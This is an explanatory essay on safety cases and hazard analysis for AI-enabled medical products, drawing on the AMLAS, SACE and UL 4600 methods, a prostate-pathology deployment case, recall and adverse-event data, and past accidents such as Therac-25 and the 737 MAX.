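A manufacturer can study three hospitals closely and still know little about a fourth, where the assignment list may change at a different hour or an old paging system may delay alerts. Supporters of deployment safety cases therefore hold that the main work begins when a particular hospital decides to install the product. Someone must then write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe in that setting.

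*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals work in such different ways that no manufacturer can realistically predict every condition its product will meet, though it accepts that regulatory approval gives confidence in how the manufacturer developed the product. British law already requires safety cases for defence, nuclear power and railways. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that health care has used them "only in a very limited way".

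Ordinary standards also rest on an argument, but usually nobody writes it down. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes how the committees behind a standard construct a generic safety case for a whole class of products by debating which evidence to require. A hospital that receives a certified product can see the evidence but cannot check whether the committee's unstated reasoning holds on its own wards.

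### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim also needs a context, because "alerts arrive on time" may be true of one ward but not another.

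A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. A log may show that every alert reached a phone within a minute, but some of those phones may have been in lockers. The team must then rule this out, or change the product or the claim.

Here is a fragment of a safety case for the ward alert, with invented details. The hospital has decided to route alerts by bed.

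| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a patient's score is high, a nurse responsible for that patient knows within 5 minutes |
| Context | Adult patients on four named wards, day and night, with the current version of the software |
| Argument | The claim holds if the software picks the right nurse and that nurse reads the alert |
| Evidence that it picks the right nurse | 200 simulated transfers at all hours, using the hospital's own record system |
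| Evidence that the nurse reads the alert | Two weeks of phone logs, and observation of four night shifts |
| Defeater | During a transfer, the recorded bed can be wrong for up to 20 minutes |
| Response | Until the new ward confirms the patient's arrival, the alert goes to the nurses in charge of both wards |

The response brings back an old problem, that each nurse in charge may assume the other is dealing with the patient, as the surgical nurse did in the evening transfer. A reviewer could enter this as a new defeater, and the team might answer it by making the alert continue until one named nurse accepts it. Without the written argument, the reviewer would have had only the 200 successful tests.

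Teams often draw larger arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. A diamond marks a claim that the team has not yet supported.

### AMLAS and the learned component

Researchers at the University of York have published a method for each of two levels of the argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) has six stages and covers the learned component, meaning the trained model together with the hardware and software it runs on.

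| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the component must help to meet |
| Requirements | Turns them into requirements that developers can test on a model |
| Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data |
| Learning | Trains the model and justifies the choices made |
| Verification | Tests the model against its safety requirements |
| Deployment | Integrates the model into the larger system and tests the result |

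Each stage ends with a piece of the safety argument, and AMLAS supplies a template for it. The method produces 34 pieces of documentation in all, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

In the requirements stage, engineers translate what the system must do in the world into requirements on the model's output. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The model outputs boxes drawn on an image, so the engineers require that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

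For a cancer-screening model, the team would set acceptable rates of correct and false detections, taking into account how well human experts perform and how closely a clinician checks the output. The accuracy a model needs can therefore differ between sites.

AMLAS assumes that the system requirements it starts from are correct and leaves the proof of this to a wider safety case. A team could follow all six stages and still build a system that sends alerts to the wrong nurse if nobody had written a requirement about transfers.

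### SACE and the system in its environment

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider case. SACE applies to systems that can make decisions without direct human control. The ward alert mostly advises people, but it automatically determines whom to contact and when to call a doctor.

The top claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The team divides this into safety within a defined operating context and safety outside it. To define the context, the team states what the system may do by itself, where and under what conditions it will work, and which situations it will encounter. The description must be detailed enough to include whatever affects safety. For an office robot that detects obstacles with lasers, the team must note which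 doors are translucent, because the sensor may not detect them. Likewise, a ward description that lists "phones" might need to record which side rooms have no signal.

The team then looks for hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation, a state of the environment and a decision by the system. In the evening transfer, the situation was the move to another ward, the state of the environment was the out-of-date assignment list, and the decision was to alert the listed nurse. The team then writes a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to keep such scenarios from causing harm. Engineers break this down into requirements for smaller and smaller parts, and at each level they must check that the design has not introduced new dangerous failures. When they reach the trained model, they use AMLAS.

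The claim about operation outside the context covers cases such as a record-system failure or a hospital opening the ward to children. The product must detect that it is operating outside its intended conditions and have a safe way to hand over to people or stop.

SACE leaves two large gaps. It assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it covers only work done before the system enters service, although its top claim covers the whole operational life.

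### UL 4600 and self-driving vehicles

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as goal-based, meaning that a developer states safety goals and argues that the vehicle meets them, but may choose its own design process. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out that the standard sets no pass mark.

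The standard does specify claims that developers must support. For example, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that, in the draft put to a vote, a claim of acceptable perception had to include at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that were not there. The standard also contains long lists of prompts so that developers consider unusual conditions they might otherwise forget.

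UL 4600 gives developers a lot of freedom, because it treats a vehicle as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the writer of the case must therefore define "safe" as well as argue that the vehicle meets the definition. The standard strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, so that developers do not accept many small risks one at a time and ignore the total.

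UL 4600 also covers the period after release, which SACE leaves out. It requires developers to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the case still hold. For the ward, one indicator might be the share of alerts that go to a nurse on a different ward from the patient. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, observe that published examples often don't explain how an indicator contributes to safety. They propose including this reasoning in the case and adding indicators to check that the original ones work as expected.

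### Paige Prostate in three NHS trusts

Jia and colleagues developed their deployment safety case during ARTICULATE PRO, a two-year study of AI in prostate cancer diagnosis at three National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals in Britain. The product, Paige Prostate Suite, analyses digital images of biopsy slides. Its detection module labels a slide as benign or suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single point most likely to be cancer and offers a map that fades out all tissue that does not look suspicious. A grading module estimates how much tumour there is and how aggressive it looks, using the Gleason scale. The team did not analyse a third module, which looks for cancer around nerves.

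Approval differed between countries. The FDA had approved the detection module only for second reading, in which pathologists consult the software after making their own judgement. The UK and European marks also covered concurrent reading, in which pathologists can consult it while still deciding. The grading module had the UK and European marks but no US approval. The hospital workflow that Jia and colleagues analysed used concurrent reading, where automation bias is a greater concern because the pathologist may not have formed an independent judgement before seeing the software's result. As a partial safeguard, the result stays hidden until the pathologist clicks an "AI button".

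The team included safety researchers from York, hospital staff from Oxford, and two people who worked for Paige during the project or afterwards. Their knowledge was useful, but the analysis was not independent of the manufacturer, and it concentrated on one of the three trusts.

### Mapping the workflows

The clinical workflow was the same at all three trusts. A clinician took biopsies, and the laboratory stained and scanned them. The software analysed slides that had the standard stain, and the grading module ran only if the detection module found something suspicious. A pathologist examined the slides, with or without the software's result, and made the diagnosis.

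The hospital did not want Paige's software to have direct access to patients' identities, so the laboratory's record system selected the relevant slides and removed the identifying details before sending them. A separate tool translated messages between the two systems. The record system then had to match the returned results to the right patient. To prevent a mismatch, the hospital's IT specialists built a "contextual launch", which creates a unique link for each patient in the record system.

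The other trusts used different connections. One linked the software to its specimen-tracking system, and another uploaded a daily export of images to the cloud. Jia and colleagues warn that pathologists who have to move between separate interfaces may associate a slide with the wrong patient. A safety argument for one trust may therefore not hold at another, even with the same model and clinical workflow.

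### The eight hazards

The team used SHARD to find hazards, a method that applies five guidewords (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect) to each flow of information. They rated the probability and severity of each hazard. "Hazard" has its general meaning here, not the one used in STPA.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: Software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
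| H2: Software flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H3: Slide is cancerous, but the marked point is benign | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4: Tissue map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H5: Tissue map includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| H6: Tissue map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H7: Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
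| H8: Output arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The wording of H7 is deliberate, because a difference does not prove that the software is wrong. Experts often disagree about Gleason scores, and the model learned from human opinions.

Four of the hazards occurred in the three patient cases that Jia and colleagues describe. In one case, the software flagged a benign slide (H2) from a patient who had cancer in another sample. In a second case, it marked a benign point (H3) when a 0.6 mm tumour lay elsewhere on the slide. The tissue map did highlight the tumour, along with some benign tissue (H5). In the third case, the software gave a Gleason score of 8 and the pathologist gave 7 (H7). An error on one slide often does not change the diagnosis, because pathologists base it on several samples from each patient.

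The ratings reflect the team's experience with the software rather than counts of how often each hazard occurred. They are also hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues say the ratings describe the risk before a clinician intervenes, but they rate a late output as negligible because pathologists can work without it, so that rating already depends on the clinician.

### Hazards from the model and from its connections

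The causes of these hazards fall partly inside the model and partly in the equipment and software connected to it.

| Where the problem arises | What goes wrong | Hazards | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It misreads tissue or grades it differently from the pathologist | H1–H7 | Testing by Paige, training on typical errors, final decision by the pathologist |
| Link to patient records | A slide image does not match the patient | H1, H2 | Contextual launch |
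| Transfer and processing | A slide fails to load, comes back late or never triggers the model | H8 | Retries, error messages, diagnosis without the software |

Some causes have to be investigated by both Paige and the hospital. For example, a scanner may produce a blurred image in which the model misses a cancer. Paige can test how the model handles blurred images, but only the hospital can find out how often its scanner produces them. Staining matters too, and Jia and colleagues cite a study of another prostate model in which differences in staining affected performance more than differences between scanners did.

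They conclude that they found new hazards which nobody could have identified during development, but their own comparison with the manufacturer's hazard log supports a more modest claim. H4 to H7 are more precise versions of an existing entry about false grading or measurement. The risk from H1, H2 and H8 was unchanged, and the tissue map had reduced the risk from H3. The team also thought the manufacturer had probably already considered the general technical failures.

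The clearest local discovery was that removing patients' identities to protect privacy created another way to attach results to the wrong patient. The contextual launch was the control for this risk. Paige could have foreseen mismatched records in general, but not this cause, because it came from one hospital's requirement.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram puts a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the event less likely, and controls on the right limit the damage. Jia and colleagues drew one for H3, the misplaced marker.

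| Part of the diagram | Entry for H3 |
|---|---|
| Cause | The model misidentifies suspicious tissue |
| Control before the event | Testing the model |
| Event | The software correctly flags the slide but marks a benign point |
| Control after the event | The tissue map shows the other suspicious areas |
| Possible consequence | The pathologist fails to find the tumour on that slide |

The layout makes it easy to see when a team has relied entirely on catching errors after they happen. If every control is on the right, the team should look for a way to prevent the event.

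The consequence in this diagram has a precedent in an earlier study, done before the tissue map existed. A pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer on a slide, saw the software mark a benign point, and changed the diagnosis to benign. Jia and colleagues still rate the severity of H3 as negligible, because pathologists at the hospital have so far found the cancer despite a misplaced marker. They would raise the rating if pathologists began, over time, to search the rest of the slide less carefully.

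### The argument and the planned monitoring

The top claim in the Paige safety case is that "sufficient controls are in place" for the risks of deploying the product in this hospital. Four supporting claims cover missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect outputs and late outputs. The team then divided these claims by cause. For instance, the claim that the contextual launch prevents mismatched records supports the claims about both missed cancers and false alarms.

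All five claims at the bottom of the published diagram carry a diamond, which means "to be developed". The evidence was to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's clinical safety team. Jia and colleagues have therefore published the structure of an argument but have not yet shown that the deployment is safe. Readers can see which evidence the hospital needs, such as test results for the contextual launch, but cannot judge whether that evidence is good enough.

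The planned monitoring would supply some of that evidence. Automated checks would test for changes in the incoming images and for declining accuracy. The hospital would also record each hazard and its consequences, compare the software's outputs with pathologists' final decisions, and note the reasons for disagreements. Regular reviews would feed the results into the hazard log, staff training and any new controls. Jia and colleagues leave the design of this system to future work, along with the question of how much pathologists come to rely on the software.

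They also want accuracy measures that reflect clinical harm. Confusing Gleason patterns 3 and 4 can do more harm than confusing 4 and 5, but a common statistic for grading models may not reflect this difference. A hospital could therefore see a good overall figure for a model that makes the more dangerous mistake.

This work takes skills that many hospitals lack. The Oxford hospital had IT specialists who could build the contextual launch, but getting enough cooperation from the suppliers of other software was still one of the main difficulties. A smaller hospital would probably have to reuse most of another hospital's safety case. That is reasonable for the parts about the model and the clinical workflow, provided somebody does a new check of the local connections.

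### Nimrod and paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been declared safe in a recent safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the air force had paid the aircraft's manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write this document. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few people there knew it existed. The manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Aerossurance's *Loss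 of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Leveson (2011) objected more broadly, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that if a safety case is an argument for why a system is safe, the people writing it know the conclusion before they begin. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs, among Leveson's objections. A hospital that has paid for the ward alert and announced a launch date might observe four quiet night shifts, accurately report that it found no problems, and stop looking.

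Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases and helped to write SACE, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research which found that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. The inquiry concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organisation that operates the equipment write them with its front-line staff. A GSN chart several yards long can look convincing merely because it is complicated, so diagrams need caution too. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York advised the inquiry that a case should argue that the risks are under control rather than that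 the system is safe. Paige's top claim takes this form.

### Challenge, defeaters and operating data

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety-case rules for offshore oil and gas, treats independent challenge as the main answer to confirmation bias. He argues that Leveson gave too little attention to the regulators in Britain and Australia who rigorously question each case. He also found no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases.

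Neither side has strong evidence about results. Wilkinson agrees that few rigorous studies exist, and notes that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, to reveal the effect of a safety case. A 2003 review of the British offshore rules found good support for the view that the rules improved hazard identification and control, but opinions differed on whether they improved safety culture.

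NHS clinical safety standards already require a hospital to write a safety case when it installs health software, but they do not guarantee that anyone will read the case critically. The reviewer of the ward-alert case should not report to the project's manager and should be able to delay the launch.

Using defeaters, that reviewer can try to build the opposite case, that the product is unsafe on these wards, and record every point the team cannot answer. This is a more definite task than asking whether the case looks complete. Each unsafe control action in an STPA is a possible defeater, and so is a FRAM finding that nurses enter their measurements in batches. The team could still choose weak objections it knows how to answer, so somebody outside the team should contribute some of the defeaters.

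Operating data can expose a mistake that authors and reviewers missed. The hospital might decide in advance that if more than 1% of alerts in a week go to a nurse on the wrong ward, it will treat the claim about alerts as false until someone finds the cause.

A safety case also needs revision when the product changes. Paige's algorithm stays fixed once the company releases a version, so a hospital knows which model its evidence describes. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on another company's language model, which can change without the product owner's control or even knowledge. A hospital's carefully reviewed safety case could then describe a model that the product no longer uses.

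## Whether harm begins in the AI component or in its interactions

A reviewer of a hospital's safety case has limited time and must choose whether to look harder at the model's test results or at the ward's phones, lists and procedures. The better choice depends on how harm usually starts. If most harm occurs because a component fails to meet its specification, verifying components deserves most of the effort. If most harm occurs while every component meets its specification, component tests would not reveal the problem.

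People can describe almost any accident as either a component fault or an interaction fault, just as engineers can treat the evening transfer as a missing specification. A fairer rule is to ask what tests against the specifications that existed before the accident would have found. By that rule, a data feed that drops messages is a component fault, and an alert that goes to the wrong nurse, even though it was delivered as specified, is an interaction fault. Sometimes the specification is wrong, and even a perfect test only confirms that the product meets it. Organisational decisions, such as cutting staff or ignoring complaints, mostly explain why nobody caught a fault in time.

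### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In a recall, a manufacturer removes a product from the market or corrects it, usually voluntarily. Four teams have studied US recalls of AI-enabled devices, and each sorted them differently. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted recalls by the root cause in the FDA's records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) classified the stated reasons for each recall. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at what went wrong in how the device worked. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matched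 recalled devices with the problems reported about them.

| Study | Devices | Recalls | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 | Software design caused 42%, and use error 1%; manufacturers were still investigating 23% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 113, of 40 devices | 75% involved software issues |
| Lee, Kramer and colleagues | 950 | 182, of 60 devices | 60% involved diagnostic or measurement errors |
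| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices | 12 had reported problems with use, 11 with software and 10 with output |

The 42% figure for software design is the best support in these studies for concentrating on components, but it does not isolate the trained model. The FDA's list of root causes has no category for trained models, so "software design" covers both the model and the conventional code around it. Software design was also the leading cause among software-related devices in general, at 32%. The category may also include interaction faults. For example, if the ward-alert product were recalled because nurses could clear an alert without visiting the patient, the manufacturer would probably record the cause as software design.

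The examples Lin and colleagues give for each recalled device suggest that the model is often not the problem. One system could open another patient's images when a clinician compared scans. Others failed to transmit data or took too long to start. In some scanners, lubricating grease left marks on images of the head. One entry describes low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, which might mean a model missed cases. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls, so a few products can shift the percentages a lot.

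Ren and colleagues' data cannot support their conclusion that deviations in use most often triggered recalls. They recorded which types of problem anyone had ever reported with each device, regardless of whether those problems led to the recall. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report or safety notice. They estimate that devices with a reported use problem were about 3.3 times as likely to be recalled at any given time, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11. Their figures on hardware are clearer. Manufacturers recalled 12% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2% of software-only products.

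A manufacturer can recall only its own product, not a hospital's assignment list, so recall records will tend to understate faults that arise between a product and its surroundings. Some faults do seem to be present from the start, since Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year and specialty. More testing before sale might have caught some of these faults, though a trial with clinicians tests both the model and how they use the product.

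### Adverse-event reports

The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database, MAUDE. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm. The analysts traced 82% of the events to problems in getting data into the device, 11% to the device's own software and 7% to how people used it. Only 25 reports, about 9%, mainly concerned an algorithm that produced a wrong result.

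The 82% is weaker evidence that harm begins outside the AI model than it looks, though Mitra and colleagues cite it when they argue for protecting devices against false data. Of the 266 reports, 184 concerned one model of mammography machine. Most of the data problems were mechanical, such as broken parts or scans that stopped midway, and the device received wrong data in only 15 reports. A broken scanner arm is still a component fault, just not one in the AI model. The analysis therefore gives little reason to put all the effort into the AI model, but it also doesn't show that most harm comes from interactions.

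Use problems were rarer than device problems but more likely to lead to harm. Ten of the 18 reports about use described harm to a patient, about four times the proportion among reports about the device (33 of 248). Part of this difference may come from the reporting rules. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that could cause serious injury even if nobody was hurt, while a user's harmless mistake probably goes unrecorded.

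Five of the reports about use come close to a pure interaction fault. People having heart attacks checked themselves with a home heart monitor, which showed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect a heart attack, which can occur while the rhythm is normal. Its readings may therefore all have been correct. At least one person delayed going to hospital because of the result. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error and pointed to the labelling.

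*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, over 98% of which involved fewer than five devices. Two reports resemble the ward-alert case in that a remote monitoring platform failed to send emergency alerts to the right recipients. Neither failure led to a severe outcome. So few reports could mean that such failures are rare or that hospitals seldom report them.

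### Why the reports cannot settle the shares

Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Without knowing which hospital was involved, investigators cannot tell whether its particular set-up caused the fault. They also may not be able to identify the model involved if a report omits the software version, since Sebin and Sebin cite an analysis in which 45% of the radiology AI devices had received a version update.

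The categories can also mislead. Two of the reports were filed as deaths, but the evidence did not point to the device in either case. In another report, software that assesses blood flow to the heart gave a negative result for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer investigated and blamed a mistake by its analyst. Babic and colleagues treat the report as misclassified because the software had not failed. A system-safety specialist would disagree, since the analyst helped to produce the result that the hospital relied on. The same event can count as a device problem or a human error, depending on where the person classifying it draws the boundary of the device.

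Researchers usually have to read the free text to find out what happened. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes an attempt to automate this with language-processing software, but the software was not accurate enough. Device codes do not identify AI products, so the researchers had to screen many reports by hand.

Many events never reach a database. US manufacturers must report them, but reporting is optional for clinicians and patients. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, people may not connect an injury with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work in places where reporting is uncommon. It is much easier for a nurse to see that a scanner has broken than that a patient got worse because an alert went to the wrong phone.

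Model errors can be just as hard to see. Babic and colleagues imagine a badly calibrated device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 have it. No report about a single patient would reveal the fault. In another example, doctors find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it, and nobody files a report. The reports therefore undercount both model errors and interaction faults, with no good way to tell which they undercount more. They also rarely include how often people used the device, so researchers cannot use them to calculate a rate of harm.

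### Four accidents

Accident investigators can reconstruct a single event in far more detail than a database entry provides. Two of the following cases involved conventional automation, and two involved vehicles with trained models.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Leveson and Turner's 1993 investigation found a timing fault behind two accidents in Texas. The operator corrected the treatment settings so quickly that the software missed part of the change, and the machine fired a beam far too strong for its configuration. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but separate hardware safeguards prevented overdoses. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software, and its safety analysis excluded programming errors. Operators had also become used to cryptic error messages, many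 of which they could dismiss with one key. Kroll and colleagues cite the case as an example of overconfidence in a design leading people to repeatedly discount incidents.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An automated function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor in the first crash had been wrongly calibrated. MCAS worked as designed, repeatedly acting on the false reading while the pilots dealt with several other warnings set off by the same sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly, but had not tested them with all those warnings at once. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Kroll and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to business pressure. They report that Boeing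 told regulators the function's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe. The NTSB found that the vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her among a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. When the software finally recognised an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay engineers had added to prevent needless stops. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the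 operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. A law firm's review, also commissioned by Cruise, blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators for the company's failure to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. That failure came after the injury and so did not cause it, but it made the accident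 harder for others to learn from.

| Case | Test of a part | Analysis of interactions | Check on the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Rapid corrections at the keyboard, or a model checker that explores event timing | A fault tree with software errors included, which would show that nothing else stops the beam | Independent follow-up of hospitals' complaints |
| 737 MAX | Calibration check on the replacement sensor | FMEA of one false sensor reading, with simulator trials that reproduce every resulting warning | Review of what pilots needed to know about MCAS |
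| Uber | Trials with people crossing away from crosswalks | STPA of the one-second delay: who stops the car if the operator is looking away? | Monitoring of operators, and a safety review before reducing the crew |
| Cruise | Trials of collision detection with a person on the ground | STPA of the command to pull over when someone is under the car | Review of how staff report accidents to regulators |

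In all four cases, a part gave a false reading or reached a wrong conclusion. None is as pure an example of an interaction fault as the evening transfer, and together they give little support to the claim that serious accidents typically happen with every part working. But the first error was not enough to cause the harm. Someone had also removed a safeguard, relied on a single sensor, or assumed that a person would step in.

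Dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% is therefore misleading. If an overdose requires both a software fault and a missing safeguard, preventing either one prevents the overdose. Testing lets engineers fix only the faults it finds, while an independent safeguard can also prevent harm from faults that nobody has found. Work on both is justified, but these four cases are too few and too famous to show how engineers should divide their time.

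### When the specification itself is wrong

Hospitals and insurers in the United States have used a model to decide which patients should get extra help with complex health needs. The model predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that this assumption disadvantaged Black patients. Kroll and colleagues explain that Black patients have had less spent on their care for equivalent conditions because of structural inequalities. The model learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified.

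The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test against its specification would have found little wrong. But at the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. If the model had ranked patients by illness, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help would have risen from 18% to 47%. The study measured access to help, not injuries, though missing that help could harm a patient. No device had malfunctioned, so nobody would have had an obvious reason to file a report.

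Kroll and colleagues note that the developers were concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of target had introduced it. Validation could have exposed the problem by comparing scores with patients' actual health. An STPA might have found it too, but only if the analysts had listed unequal access to care as a loss. The remedy was to change the component: Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. System-safety specialists can fairly call this a requirements failure, but it was data scientists who used data to find and fix it.

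### The problem of hindsight

In experiments in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that once people know how an event ended, they tend to think the outcome was easier to predict than it was. Investigators of a crash may find hurried managers, confusing procedures and ignored warnings, and conclude that these caused it, even though most large organisations have all three and few have a disaster. Unless investigators compare the company with others that had no accident, they could make almost any accident look systemic.

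Kroll and colleagues argue that major disasters are not freak events, because people inside the organisations usually knew about the risks beforehand and failed to act. Documents from before an accident are good evidence for this because hindsight can't have influenced them. A US congressional committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. This doesn't prove that managers should have singled out the engineer's question, because nobody has counted the similar questions that turned out not to matter.

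Hindsight makes component faults look easier to foresee too. The timing fault in the Therac-25 seems obvious to test for once someone has described it, but before the accidents a tester would have had to think of an operator who typed unusually fast. Investigators also tend to blame the last person who could have prevented the harm, because that person's mistake is the easiest to see.

The Therac-20 allows a rare comparison because it had the same software fault as the Therac-25 but kept its hardware safeguards, and its patients did not receive the overdoses. This is much better evidence for the importance of the safeguards than a list of the manufacturer's management problems. Hindsight therefore weakens claims about how often accidents have systemic causes more than it weakens explanations of a single accident, especially if they rest on engineering evidence or a comparison like this one.

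### The five-stage pathway from model failure to harm

Sebin and Sebin propose tracing each problem through five stages instead of assigning it to the model or the system. The last column applies their stages to the ward alert.

| Stage | What happens | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | The data, target, measurements or design contain a weakness | Few patients in the training data took beta-blockers |
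| AI behaviour | The weakness affects the output | The model gives such a patient a falsely low score |
| Human and workflow response | People accept, question, delay or ignore the output | The nurse sees the low score and puts off the next measurement |
| Decision or system effect | Testing, treatment or use of staff changes | The doctor hears about the patient two hours late |
| Harm | The patient is injured, or care gets worse in another way | The patient suffers lasting organ damage |

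Staff can interrupt the chain at any point, for example if the nurse notices that the patient looks ill. Events can also skip stages or start partway through. A model may correctly identify more patients who need a specialist, and the extra referrals may then lengthen the waiting list until some patients come to harm. Sebin and Sebin want to avoid treating every model error as an injury or assuming that a correct output must be safe.

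With counts at each stage, a hospital could work out where its own problems begin. Suppose the model flags 850 of every 1,000 deteriorating patients and misses 150. If 4% of the flagged patients get no timely help and routine observation fails to catch 10% of the missed patients, there are 34 failures in the first group and 15 in the second. About 69% of the 49 failures then follow a correct score. On an otherwise identical ward where only 1% of flagged patients get no timely help, the share falls to about 36%. The model is equally accurate on both wards, but the first should work first on its response to alerts and the second on the model's misses.

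Sebin and Sebin acknowledge that existing evidence is not enough to determine how often AI causes harm in health care, how severe that harm is or what its long-term effects are. Adverse-event reports do not record how often the AI was used, experiments often rely on written cases, and many audits do not look beyond the model's output or the clinician's decision. Sebin and Sebin chose their sources to illustrate the pathway, without a systematic search, and nobody has yet tested their framework prospectively on a live deployment.

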